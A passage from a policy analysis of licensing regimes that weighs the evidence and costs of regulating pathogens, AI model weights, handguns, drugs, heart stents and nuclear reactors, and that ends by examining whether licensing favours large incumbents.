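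Even these adjusted figures probably overstate the effect of the rules. Funding for anthrax research rose sharply after the attacks, and a field growing that fast has to build laboratories and train people before it can publish much. Morse adds that the study did not account for the type of research or the rising cost of animal experiments in secure laboratories. One comparison organism can't correct for all these factors. The number of papers is also a crude measure of value, since a successful vaccine might be worth more than a hundred papers. Papers on both regulated pathogens still increased, so the rules did not stop the research.

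Interviews give better evidence that the rules slowed people down, but they don't show the total delay. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, told Grant (*Biosecurity laws hobble research*) that clearance for the most secure laboratory took about a month in 1998. By 2010, clearance for even a less secure one took six to nine months, partly because the Army had added its own rules. Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, heard from researchers who had spent research money on guards, cameras and walls. In *Opportunity Cost Case Studies BSAT Regulations and DURC Policies*, Berger (2018) also counts less visible losses, such as abandoned projects and missed training.

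In one survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of researchers agreed that the government should regulate these pathogens, and respondents rated staff vetting as the most effective part of the rules. Paperwork drew more complaints. Casman gave the example of having to record a sample's exact volume when moving it between containers in the same laboratory. The record does little to prevent theft, because a thief could grow more from a tiny amount. A regulator could probably cut compliance costs considerably by dropping such requirements while keeping the vetting.

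### Protecting AI model weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the regulator can no longer withdraw it. A licence for a dangerous model would therefore need security conditions much like those for pathogens. The developer would have to record where every copy is, vet everyone who can access one, protect the buildings and computers, and log each access.

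*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) defines five levels of security that a licence could refer to. The first should stop amateurs, the third should stop criminal gangs and some insiders, and the fifth is for a developer that a powerful state has made a priority target. A regulator could require a higher level as a model's abilities become more dangerous. It would have to announce any requirement for the highest level years in advance, because developers can't quickly rebuild a data centre or replace its chips.

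Model weights are easier to protect than pathogens in one way, because a trained microbiologist can dig anthrax out of the ground, while weights have no natural source. But a thief can copy weights without removing anything, so counting the developer's copies won't reveal a theft. The developer also has to control what leaves its computers.

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. An ordinary connection of one gigabit a second could send that out in just over two hours. A server that only answers users' questions might need to send 40 kilobytes of text a second, and if the developer capped it at that rate, a thief would need about 290 days to copy the model. However, a thief who controlled 1,000 such servers could copy a different part of the model from each and finish in seven hours. The developer would therefore need to monitor for unusual traffic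 as well as cap each server's output.

Researchers' convenience is a more ordinary obstacle to securing model weights. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that some weights are still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops. Keeping them inside a data centre would be safer but would slow some experiments.

Securing a model's weights doesn't protect the knowledge of how to train it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a training method may be spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that someone can give it away in a brief conversation. A rival that learned the method could train a similar model without stealing the weights. Licence conditions could limit who sees the most important methods, but this would stop colleagues from helping each other.

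Some security costs, such as walls, secure chips and new software, come mainly at the start. Others recur every year, including guards, monitoring, renewed vetting, audits and the wages of experts who try to break in. Delays in giving new staff access also create a recurring cost. If a company hired 200 researchers a year on salaries of $500,000 each, and they waited six months for access to the weights, it would pay them $50 million a year for time when they couldn't do much of their job.

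The security standard also has to rise over time. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo warns that AI will increasingly help attackers who have few resources. Defences that stopped criminal gangs when the developer got its licence might not stop them three years later, so the regulator should test security against current attacks at each renewal instead of checking that the original equipment is still there.

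## Measuring whether licensing reduces harm

Suppose a country has 50 chlorine plants and, without licensing, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major release in any year. The country has a 61% chance of going ten years without a major release. If licensing cuts the risk at every plant by 90%, that chance rises to 95%. A decade without a major release is likely either way, so it can't show whether licensing prevented anything.

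Comparing different places provides more data, but places that choose licensing tend to differ in other ways from places that don't. *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* (Siegel, 2024) compared 48 American states and found lower gun homicide rates where buyers needed a permit. However, the states that adopted permits already had lower rates, so some of the gap may come from whatever had made those states less violent.

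### What each kind of study can establish

A before-and-after study measures harm in one place before and after a change in the law. It can show whether harm rose or fell, and when, but not whether the law was the cause, because a recession in the same year could have had the same effect.

Comparing jurisdictions over time can remove the effects of causes common to all of them. The researcher subtracts the change in harm in places that kept their law from the change in the place that altered it, as the reviewers of graduated driving licences did with older drivers in Nova Scotia. This gives the right answer only if harm would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the new law. The method is still much better than comparing places in a single year, which is how researchers have often studied gun laws, according to *Development of the RAND State Firearm Law Database and Supporting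 Materials* (Hoch, Nabel and colleagues, 2026).

A structural economic model is a set of equations for how firms and buyers make decisions. Researchers fit the equations to data on prices and sales, then calculate what would happen under a rule that nobody has tried, such as a requirement for longer clinical trials. No other method can do this, but the results depend on equations that researchers can only partly check against the data.

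### Handgun permits in Missouri and Connecticut

US federal law requires licensed gun dealers to check a buyer's background but exempts private sellers. Some states therefore require all handgun buyers to get a permit first. Missouri began requiring permits, issued by the local sheriff, in 1921 and repealed the law in August 2007. Connecticut introduced permits in 1995.

Webster and colleagues, in *Effects of the repeal of Missouri's handgun purchaser licensing law on homicides* (2014), controlled for changes in poverty, unemployment, policing and other factors. In one analysis, which compared Missouri with its eight neighbours up to 2010, the repeal was associated with a 22% rise in gun homicides. Homicides without guns hardly changed, which suggests that the cause was related to guns.

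The repeal came just before the 2008 recession, which may have affected violent states differently from peaceful ones. To address this, Hasegawa, Webster and Small (2019), in *Bracketing in the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design to Address Concerns about History*, split the neighbouring states into two groups by their homicide rates in the 1990s.

| Gun homicides per 100,000 people a year | 1999–2007 | 2008–2016 | Change | Implied effect of Missouri's repeal |
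|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri | 4.7 | 6.1 | +1.4 | |
| All eight neighbours | 4.2 | 4.4 | +0.2 | +1.2 (24%) |
| Three more violent neighbours | 5.2 | 5.3 | +0.1 | +1.3 (27%) |
| Five less violent neighbours | 2.7 | 3.2 | +0.5 | +0.9 (17%) |

If the recession's effect steadily grew or shrank with a state's usual level of violence, the true effect of the repeal should lie between 17% and 27%.

Missouri also adopted a "Stand Your Ground" law in 2007, which widened the right to kill in self-defence. Of the sixteen other states that passed similar laws within a few years, only Oklahoma had a larger rise than Missouri, and only on one of the two comparisons. Riots in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014 may have weakened policing, but Missouri's rise was already larger than its neighbours' by 2013.

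Hasegawa and colleagues ran the same calculation for other states, as if each had repealed a permit law in 2007. Missouri's rise was the third largest of 38 when they used less violent neighbours for comparison, and the second largest of 37 when they used more violent ones. A state picked at random would rank that high about 8% of the time in the first comparison and 5% in the second. This evidence is fairly good, but less conclusive than the study's 95% confidence interval of 11% to 35% suggests. The interval accounts for chance variation in deaths, but not for sudden changes that affect only one state.

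Connecticut has no convenient set of neighbours to compare it with, so researchers built an artificial comparison state by averaging other states, weighted to match Connecticut's record before its licensing law. The review *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* reports that the original study using this method found 40% fewer gun homicides after the law. A simpler comparison found a smaller fall. A later study with data to 2017, *Purchaser licensing, point-of-sale background check laws, and firearm homicide and suicide*, estimated the fall at 27.8%.

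The later study also estimated that gun homicides rose by 47.3% in Missouri after the repeal, about twice the earlier estimates. But it found an 18.1% rise in homicides without guns, which the repeal should not have caused directly. If the same factors also raised gun homicides by 18.1%, the repeal accounts for a rise of about 25%, close to what Hasegawa and colleagues found.

Reviewers disagree about the strength of the evidence on firearm licensing. County Health Rankings' *Firearm licensing laws* calls it "strong", while RAND rates it as "limited", according to the website We Are The Mighty. The disagreement is partly about wording, because RAND's *Effects of Concealed-Carry Laws on Violent Crime* (2020) defines "limited" to mean that at least one sound study found a significant effect and no equally good study contradicted it. After reviewing 207 studies of gun policy, RAND (2026) reported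 increased confidence that permits may reduce homicides.

More studies of the same two states can't fully settle the question. RAND's *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* notes that there are only 50 states to compare and gun homicides are statistically rare. Webster worked on both the original Missouri study and the 2019 re-analysis. Permits probably do reduce gun homicides, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Neither Siegel's comparison nor the study with data to 2017 found a consistent benefit from background checks alone. One possible reason is that a permit requires the buyer to apply to an official, while a check at the point of sale relies on the seller to start it.

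### The 1962 drug law

Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies around 1960, mostly in Europe. The FDA kept it off the American market using its existing power to refuse drugs that companies hadn't shown to be safe, though some American doctors received it for experimental use. The scandal still helped to pass a 1962 law that required companies to prove their drugs were effective as well as safe, gave the FDA control over clinical trials, and removed its 180-day limit for refusing a drug.

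Studies of this law therefore compare a stricter licence with a looser one, and they can't credit the stricter one with stopping thalidomide.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs containing new chemical compounds a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. The number had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the 1962 law, so a before-and-after comparison could mislead. Peltzman fitted an equation to the earlier years, based mainly on the size of the drug market. It accounted for nearly all of the drop before 1962 and predicted about 41 new drugs a year afterwards, far more than the 16.1 that companies introduced.

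A comparison with Britain provides a rough check. American companies introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as British companies in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. Britain began its own safety reviews in 1964, so the comparison may understate the American decline.

Peltzman valued the missing drugs by estimating consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they paid. A single year's new drugs gave buyers a surplus of $51.9 million a year if introduced before the law and $9.9 million a year if introduced after it. At a 10% interest rate, losing the $42 million difference every year forever is equivalent to losing $420 million at once, and each year's smaller batch of new drugs added another loss of this size.

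The law would still have been worthwhile if it had stopped people from wasting more than that on useless drugs. Peltzman reasoned that doctors would stop prescribing such drugs after trying them. But drugs introduced in 1960–62 had 8.3% of prescriptions in their categories after one year and the same share after four. Peltzman concluded that there was little waste to prevent, and that the law cost patients as much as a 5–10% tax on their medicines.

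The weakest assumption is that doctors learn quickly which drugs work. If most patients with a condition recover anyway, a doctor can prescribe a useless drug for decades and see most patients get better. An official review later judged about 1,050 of roughly 3,400 products from before 1962 to be ineffective. Peltzman's own check, which used a deliberately broad definition of doubtful, also found that the American Medical Association had doubts about 16 of 80 new drugs from just before the law (20%) and 9 of 94 from after it (10%). Peltzman replied that the money wasted on ineffective drugs was still much less than the benefit lost because of the law. However, most of these calculations leave out new combinations of old drugs, which the association criticised heavily and which outnumbered new compounds by nearly six to one before the law.

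The surplus figures are also less precise than they look, because two ways of estimating how strongly buyers responded to price gave results that differed tenfold. Peltzman used values halfway between them.

The 1973 paper does not estimate the law's effect on safety. Peltzman calls its method "inadequate" for unusually harmful or beneficial drugs, but reports that a separate analysis of these made the law look worse. It is hard to judge from a few years of data whether the law prevents rare disasters. Suppose the law cost patients $350 million a year, and a drug disaster would do $7 billion of harm. Preventing an average of one disaster every 20 years would cover the cost. But if disasters happened at that rate without the law, there would still be a 66% chance of none in the eight years after 1962 that Peltzman studied.

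Peltzman makes a convincing case that the law greatly reduced the number of new drugs. The evidence that it left patients worse off is much weaker.

### Heart stents in Europe and the United States

A coronary stent is a small tube that holds open a narrowed artery in the heart. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) studied stents sold from 2004 to 2013. During this period, European certifiers required evidence that a stent was safe, and the FDA also required evidence that it worked, usually from a large randomised trial.

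The European rule gave doctors an average of 39 stents to choose from, compared with 11 in the United States. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier. But doctors had less evidence about the stents sold only in Europe. Companies had published a trial for 20% of them, with an average of 280 patients per trial, compared with 85% and 1,313 patients for FDA-approved stents.

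Grennan and Town could test whether the extra trials were useful because European hospitals were already buying some stents that were still in American trials. Hospitals' use of these stents grew and became steadier over time. Neither happened with stents that were not in American trials. The best explanation is that European doctors were learning from the American results.

Those doctors seem to have learned almost nothing from their own use of the stents, perhaps because nobody systematically recorded which patient got which stent and what happened next. This is a serious problem for Peltzman's assumption that experience soon exposes a bad drug, although stents and drugs may differ.

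Grennan and Town then used a structural model to estimate the best length of trial. It weighs the value of better information against higher costs and later access. They found that:

- Longer trials could raise the total benefit from stents in Europe by 3–7%. The best trials would be at least 16–17 months longer than European rules required.
- American policy was statistically indistinguishable from the best policy in the model.
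- If the United States had tested as little as Europe, the benefit in Europe would have fallen by 6.4%, because European doctors would have lost the American evidence.
- If monitoring after approval could teach doctors as much as a trial, at no extra cost, the benefit would rise by 15–18%.

These figures depend heavily on the model. The abstract of an earlier version of *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* put the possible European gain at 20%. The study also can't show how much a safety requirement is worth, because both regions had one. European recalls could not show this either, because the EU had no public database of them.

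### How approval can enlarge a market

Suppose half of all new treatments are worth $100 to a patient, the other half do $120 of harm, and nobody can tell which is which. A patient who picks one at random loses $10 on average, so nobody buys any. If companies have to test their treatments and publish the results, patients will buy the good half, and sales will go up even though the regulator may allow only half as many products.

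*Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009; final version 2010) develops this idea in a mathematical model. In the model, neither the firm nor the regulator knows exactly how good a product is. The firm can run up to two public experiments before it applies, and because the regulator can refuse approval, the firm has a reason to run more than it otherwise would. Buyers then know more about products they haven't tried and switch to better ones sooner. This happens even if approval does little to improve the products themselves.

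There is some evidence that regulation can enlarge the market for the products it covers. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff cite research linking early American food regulation to higher consumption of the regulated foods. Grennan and Town estimate that the stent market would shrink significantly without any testing.

Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff argue that cost-benefit studies such as Peltzman's miss this benefit. But Peltzman did consider whether the 1962 law had made buyers keener on new drugs, and found that demand for them fell. One possible explanation is that buyers already trusted the FDA's earlier safety checks.

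Confidence in a licensed technology is only useful if the tests are good. Their model leaves out disasters, which do more harm in a larger market when testers have missed the danger. For instance, an approved AI system with a hidden flaw might be used in far more hospitals than one that doctors distrusted.

### When the worst outcome has never happened

None of these methods can directly measure whether licensing prevents a kind of catastrophe that has never happened. A before-and-after study would count zero catastrophes in both periods. A comparison of countries could mislead even after a catastrophe, because a virus made with the help of an AI model in a country that doesn't require licences would also kill people in countries that do.

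Sales data would also not help measure whether licensing AI models reduces harm. Doctors' choices of stent are some evidence of how dangerous they think each one is, because the patient bears most of the risk. But the victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model, so its customers might keep paying for it despite the harm.

The costs of a licence are easier to observe than its benefits, which can bias an evaluation against it. Peltzman could count the drugs that companies stopped introducing, but not any disasters that were avoided. Evaluators can partly address this by calculating how much a licence must reduce risk to justify its cost. If it costs society $2 billion a year and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, it has to reduce the chance of one by at least 0.2 percentage points a year. Experts can then debate whether the tests are good enough to achieve that reduction,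 though they can't verify the answer.

Regulators can still measure the effect on common harms, such as fraud and minor cyberattacks. A fall in these would be encouraging, but it would be weak evidence about the effect on rare attacks by skilled people. Regulators can also use methods from the better studies when they design the scheme. If they phase in a requirement at different times for similar low-risk products, they can compare the earlier group with the later one. They could also give a random sample of low-risk applications a full review to see what the usual lighter review misses. Comparisons within one agency are also useful, as in the studies of drugs that the FDA approved just before its deadlines.

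A new regime should record the following from its first day, and ideally for a few years before it:

- Incidents and near misses, with the same definitions for licensed and unlicensed products. Graduated driving licences show why this should include people outside the rules, since crashes fell at 16 but rose at 18.
- Where each harmful product came from. Li, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Examining a Hypothesized Causal Chain for the Effects of the 2007 Repeal*, for example, used records of whether homicide guns had been bought recently and in the same state.
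- Faults that reviewers found, and what applicants changed as a result.
- The share of deliberately planted faults that reviewers caught.
- The length of each delay, and the products that firms abandoned or launched only abroad.
- What happened to refused products that went on sale in other countries. If they caused no unusual harm there, some of the refusals were probably mistakes.

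## Counting what a licence costs

The application fee is the easiest cost of a licence to look up, and usually one of the smallest. The chlorine firm might pay a regulator $100,000 to read its application, after spending $2 million on tank tests and wind studies. It then has to build a $20 million wall, and pay for inspections and record-keeping every year the plant runs. If the plant opens a year late, society also loses the $35 million in benefits it would have provided that year.

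| Cost | What it includes | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | The regulator's time | The applicant, or taxpayers if they subsidise the regulator |
| Evidence | Tests, trials and writing the application | The applicant, and customers if prices rise |
| Changes to the product | Redesign and extra safety features | The applicant, and customers if prices rise |
| Continuing compliance | Inspections, records, security and annual fees | The licence holder, and customers if prices rise |
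| Delay | Idle staff, lost sales and lost benefits | The applicant, and the people who would have used the product |

Some of this spending would happen without a licence. A careful firm might build the wall anyway, and if a safety standard already required it, the wall would be a cost of the standard. Only the extra spending counts as a cost of the licence, and it is hard to measure because nobody sees what the firm would have spent without the licence.

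### NuScale's first reactor design

NuScale Power is an American company that designs small reactors for assembly in a factory. In December 2016 it asked the NRC to certify its first design, the US600, as a standard design that other companies could build.

NuScale's application to the NRC ran to more than 12,000 pages. The company also submitted 14 separate reports on particular methods and features, and gave NRC staff access to another 2 million pages. According to NuScale Power (2020), preparing the information took more than $500 million and 2 million hours of work.

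The review itself was much cheaper. NuScale paid about $70 million for more than 250,000 staff hours, according to Reuters Events' *NRC fees stifle innovation, say operators, analysts* (2021), so it spent about seven dollars on evidence for every dollar it paid for the review. It had also paid more than $11 million for 43,000 hours of discussions before it applied, according to Atomic Insights' *History Made as NuScale Files First SMR Application With U.S. Nuke Regulators*.

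This review was long even for a reactor. The NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025) gives an average of 179,395 staff hours for six design certifications, with a range of 108,000 to 257,104.

The $500 million probably overstates what the licence cost, because NuScale would have had to do much of the engineering anyway. For example, the NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) notes that NuScale had not finished designing the reactor's pipes when it applied, and it would have needed that design to build the reactor. NuScale's investors also didn't bear the whole cost. The Department of Energy's *NRC Approves First U.S. Small Modular Reactor Design* (2020) credits the approval to more than $400 million of government funding since 2014.

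NuScale also changed the design during the review. Tests of a new type of emergency cooling valve led to a series of modifications, and both sides had to redo some of their analysis. Another problem was that boron, which absorbs neutrons and so helps to keep the reactor shut down, could have spread unevenly after the emergency cooling system switched on, allowing the chain reaction to restart. Fixing such a problem is counted as a cost of licensing, even though finding it is the main reason to have a review.

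Other costs were easier to avoid. The NRC found that its reviewers didn't always know how much their part of the design mattered for safety, so they may have spent too long on minor risks. It gave NuScale no estimate of the staff hours at the start, and exceeded its own internal estimates. NuScale caused some of the delay too. The NRC proposed that the company answer questions within 30 days, but NuScale asked for 60 and met that limit only about 70% of the time.

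The NRC finished its technical review of NuScale's US600 design in August 2020, within the planned 42 months. The Department of Energy expected full certification a year later, but it didn't come until 2023. Nobody has built a US600, and by the time it was certified NuScale had already applied for approval of a more powerful design.

### What the second design could reuse

The newer design, the US460, has six reactor modules that produce 77 megawatts each, instead of twelve that produce 50. The NRC accepted the application in July 2023 and approved the design in May 2025, after 22 months, compared with about 41 months for the US600. The NRC says the review also used 8% fewer resources than planned.

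Much of the earlier work was reusable. The NRC can approve a report on a single method, and the company can then cite it in later applications. The NRC's evaluation of the US460 refers to a method the agency approved in 2016 for deciding which parts matter most to safety. The NRC's *Topical Reports for the NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval* lists other reports on control-room staffing, building design and the effects of earthquakes on structures.

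The NRC's staff and its independent advisory committee also concentrated on what had changed since the US600, an approach the committee called a "delta" review. Finan (2025), in *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency*, recommends this approach for later versions of a reactor. The danger is that small changes can add up, as they did in the reviews of the hip implants and the 737 MAX. The committee looked specifically at the 54% increase in each module's power and the changes that supported it, which should have reduced that danger.

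Reuse probably explains only part of the saving. The NRC changed its procedures after the first review, and the US460 received a "standard design approval", which is less binding than a certification. But the comparison suggests that an applicant's first licence can cost far more than its second, and that attributing the whole $500 million to a single design would be misleading.

### Paying the regulator by the hour

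Congress requires the NRC to recover nearly all of its budget, apart from some excluded activities, from the companies it regulates. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets out how the agency will raise about $819 million. Roughly $188 million comes from charges for specific work, such as application reviews. Most of the rest comes from annual fees, including $5.55 million for each operating reactor. At that rate, a reactor would pay $222 million over 40 years, about three times NuScale's bill for the design review.

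The NRC's standard rate for a review is $337 an hour. Less than half of that covers the salaries and benefits of staff who work directly on reviews and inspections, and the rest pays for support staff and other overheads. The rate can rise when staff leave, because the overheads are spread over fewer hours. The NRC expected to lose the equivalent of 121 full-time staff in 2026, so the rate rose from $318 even though the budget used to calculate it fell by 3%.

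Under a law passed in 2024, companies applying to license advanced reactors have paid a reduced hourly rate for certain work since October 2025. The rate is now $154, which excludes overheads. At that rate, a certification that took the average 179,395 hours would cost the applicant about $28 million instead of $60 million. Taxpayers pay for more of the review, since it still uses the same resources.

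Even a large discount on fees has a limited effect when evidence costs so much. If the NRC had halved NuScale's $70 million bill, the company's combined spending on evidence and the review would have fallen by only about 6%.

Fees matter more to a young company with no income. In 2021 Peter Hastings of Kairos Power said that the company had already paid $2 million in NRC fees, before the formal review had even started, for a demonstration reactor that would never earn any money. But Caroline Cochran, a co-founder of the reactor company Oklo, argued that applicants should have "skin in the game", because very low fees would attract frivolous applications made for publicity. Reuters Events also reported that two former NRC commissioners and the head of a nuclear think tank worried that relying on applicants' fees made it hard for the agency to hire reviewers before applications arrived.

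The fee caps that the NRC introduced in June 2026 deal with a different problem, that applicants couldn't predict their bills. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), the same think tank, generally supports fee reform but opposed the caps when the NRC proposed them. It doubted that they were legal and pointed out that Congress had not provided money to cover staff costs when a review goes over the cap.

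The FDA charged drug companies a flat fee of $4.68 million for an application with clinical data in the year to September 2026. Tetenov's average of $119.2 million for late-stage trials is about 25 times as much. Many trials cost less. Thomas Moore and colleagues (2018), in *Estimated Costs of Pivotal Trials for Novel Therapeutic Agents*, put the median cost of a single trial of the kind companies rely on for approval at $19 million, which is still about four times the fee. A regulator that wants to make drug approval cheaper should therefore look first at the trials it requires.

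### The 17% and €400,000 figures for the EU AI Act

People arguing about the EU's AI Act often say that it adds 17% to the cost of developing an AI system, or that compliance costs up to €400,000. The two figures measure different things, though both go back to a 2021 study for the European Commission by Andrea Renda and colleagues at the think tank CEPS and two consultancies.

The 17% is the cost of meeting the Act's requirements for one "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants, as a share of the system's development cost. The study assumed that an average system costs €170,000 to develop and estimated that a firm would spend about €29,000 on data, documentation, information for users, human oversight and accuracy.

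The €400,000 is mainly the cost of a quality management system, a company's procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. The study estimated that setting one up costs €193,000 to €330,000 and maintaining it costs €71,400 a year. The highest setup estimate plus one year's maintenance comes to €401,400. A company needs only one system however many products it sells, and many companies, such as makers of medical devices, already have one.

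*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) gives the €400,000 figure and then introduces the 17% with the words "put differently", as if the two were the same cost. But €400,000 is more than twice the development cost of the study's average system. It would be 17% of the development cost only for a system that cost about €2.4 million.

The larger mistake was to apply the 17% to all AI. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, predicted that it would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. Moritz Laurer, Renda and Timothy Yeung replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems at firms that weren't already doing any of the required work. The Commission expected 5–15% of AI systems to be high-risk. If the share were 10% and every system cost the same,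 the average increase across all AI would be at most 1.7%.

The Commission's estimate was lower still, at €6,000 to €7,000 for a €170,000 system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to check that it complied. It counted human oversight separately, as a cost to users of €5,000 to €8,000 a year. The rest of the gap probably reflects work that firms would do anyway. The Commission had a reason to prefer low figures because it was proposing the law, and the Act's critics had a reason to prefer high ones.

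Later research has made it even less certain how many firms will have to pay. In 2023 the German institute appliedAI examined 106 AI systems used in business and classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk. It couldn't tell which group the other 40% belonged to. A firm with one of these unclassified systems may have to pay lawyers to find out whether the rules apply, a cost the 17% doesn't include.

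### Compliance costs for a frontier developer

The 2021 study cannot show what a licence would cost a frontier developer. The Commission's original proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and a system that costs €170,000 has little in common with GPT-6 Astra. The estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations for that model would have cost about $1.3 billion at the rough chip-rental price used earlier, $14 million per 10²⁵ operations. Nothing in the study supports applying the 17% to this sum, which would give a compliance bill of more than $220 million.

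It makes more sense to add up what a developer would have to buy. A team of 100 people at $500,000 each a year would cost $50 million, or just under 4% of the cost of that training run. A regulator that spent 250,000 hours on the model, about as long as the NRC spent on the US600, would charge $84 million at the NRC's standard rate, or about 6%. These allowances are generous, and including the cost of failed training runs and experiments in the development total would make the percentages smaller.

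The percentages should also fall over time if the compliance work stays the same. Woodward and Rogoyski write in *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) that the cost of leading AI models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. After two years at that rate, the training run would cost between $5 billion and $16 billion, and the $50 million spent on the team would be less than 1% of that.

Delay could easily cost a developer more than its compliance team does. If rivals usually match a new model within six months, a 30-day review uses up a sixth of the developer's lead. If the rivals face the same review, they are delayed too and the developer may lose little, but its customers still get every model a month later.

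### A ledger for a 12-month review

Suppose a firm develops software that warns nurses when a hospital patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The firm needs a $40 million trial to get a licence, and the regulator charges a $3 million fee. During the review, the firm keeps on 60 staff, who cost $250,000 a year each, to answer questions and maintain the software.

Once on sale, the software would earn the firm $4 million a month in profit and give patients benefits worth $12 million a month, beyond what hospitals pay for it. American government agencies value preventing one death at very roughly $12 million, so the software might save about one life a month.

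| Cost | 12-month review | 3-month review |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | $3 million | $3 million |
| Evidence | $40 million | $40 million |
| Staff during the review | $15 million | $3.75 million |
| Lost profit | $48 million | $12 million |
| Lost public benefit | $144 million | $36 million |
| **Total** | **$250 million** | **$94.75 million** |

With a 12-month review, the public's loss is the largest cost, at 58% of the total, and it doesn't appear in the firm's accounts. With a 3-month review, the trial is the largest cost. The public's loss exceeds the cost of the trial once the review lasts more than about three months and ten days. The fee is small in both cases.

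Shortening the review to three months would save nine months, worth about $47 million to the firm and $108 million to patients. The firm would therefore gain from paying, say, an extra $20 million to fund more reviewers if this shortened the review by that much.

Several assumptions make the cost of delay look large. The ledger counts each month of delay as a month of sales lost for good, which is right if a better product will replace this one on a fixed date. If the software would sell for eight years whenever it started, a year's delay would only postpone the profits and benefits, which roughly halves both losses at a 10% interest rate. The public would also lose less if hospitals could already buy something nearly as good, and some of the firm's lost profit would then go to a rival, which is not a loss to society.

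The ledger is also based on the assumption that the software works. If one in five such products were useless, the expected public loss from a 12-month review would fall from $144 million to about $115 million. If some were dangerous, keeping those products out of hospitals for longer would be a benefit.

Finan gives the example of hearings that the NRC had to hold on new reactors even when nobody objected, which added delay but little scrutiny. According to an Idaho National Laboratory analysis that Finan cites, they typically delayed a licence by about six months and offered little benefit. The NRC now conducts them mainly on paper, and a recent one took ten weeks. For the sepsis software, a six-month delay with no benefit would cost about $104 million, more than twice as much as the trial.

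Deciding whether to shorten a review is harder when the extra time does find faults. Cutting the sepsis review from twelve months to three saves $155 million. If a serious fault would cause $5 billion of harm, the shorter review is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of missing one by less than about 3 percentage points.

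## Testing whether the scheme favours large incumbents

A licence that costs two firms the same amount can harm one far more than the other. If the firm harmed more is an entrant (a firm trying to join the market), incumbents face less competition, and customers may pay higher prices for worse products. Critics of AI licensing often suspect that its real purpose is to protect incumbents. The incumbents' advantage can come from several sources, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

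### Where the advantage comes from

Fixed costs are the most obvious source of advantage for large incumbents. If a licence costs $10 million, that is 0.1% of a year's sales for a firm that sells $10 billion, and 20% for one that sells $50 million. The gap matters less if firms pay only once, because over ten years of steady sales the cost is 0.01% and 2% of sales. But if the smaller firm makes a 10% profit on its sales, the licence still costs it two years' profit.

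Waiting also costs small firms more. Suppose two firms have each spent $100 million on a product, and each waits two years for a licence to sell it. A large firm that can raise money at 8% a year loses about $17 million. A start-up whose investors want 30% loses $69 million. Part of that 30% pays investors for the risk that the start-up fails, so the licence doesn't cause the whole difference. Cutting the wait to one year would save the large firm about $9 million and the start-up $39 million, so faster reviews help small firms most even when they apply to everyone.

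A firm that has applied before knows what evidence the regulator wants. *Navigating Medical Device Certification*, an interview study of European device makers and certifiers, found that both groups often thought small companies were at a disadvantage. One certifier said larger firms "might have whole departments just for regulation".

Large firms can also influence the rules by paying lobbyists and sparing engineers to sit on the committees that write technical standards. Burnat and Davidson point to research arguing that the EU's AI Act relies on standards bodies that AI vendors influence. Incumbents may even defend a rule they once opposed. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, quotes the economist Kip Viscusi on American limits for cotton dust, which damages textile workers' lungs. Once the large textile firms had paid to comply, they stopped asking for changes, presumably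 because the cost now kept newcomers out.

Finally, new rules often exempt existing facilities. If a government requires a $20 million second wall at new chlorine plants but not at old ones, the owner of an old plant saves $20 million and has a reason to keep the plant running, since a replacement would need the wall.

Existing products can delay the approval of newer ones even when a licensing scheme has no exemptions. The University of Texas at Austin's *Old Drug Standards Delay New Drug Approvals* (2020) describes a study by Francisco Polidoro of 291 drugs approved over 35 years. More than half of the new drugs took over 20 months to win approval when the FDA had more information about older drugs for the same condition, compared with 20% when it had less. The delay may be reasonable, because patients who already have a good treatment lose less by waiting, but it still helps the firm whose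 drug was approved first.

### How a neutral regulator can favour large firms

In the mathematical model in Carpenter's 2004 paper, large firms get faster decisions even though all firms are equally safe and have the same political influence, and the regulator has no wish to help any of them. The paper argues that researchers can therefore be misled when they follow George Stigler's theory of capture and infer a regulation's purpose from who gains by it.

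In the model, the regulator watches evidence about a drug's dangers build up and decides when to stop. If it approves a dangerous drug, its reputation suffers permanently, because a recall only confirms the mistake. If it waits, it learns more, but patients who want the drug complain. It therefore approves the drug once the estimated danger is low enough that more information isn't worth the delay.

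The regulator's remaining uncertainty after a review of length *t* is

*S(t) = 1 / (1/s + t/σ²)*

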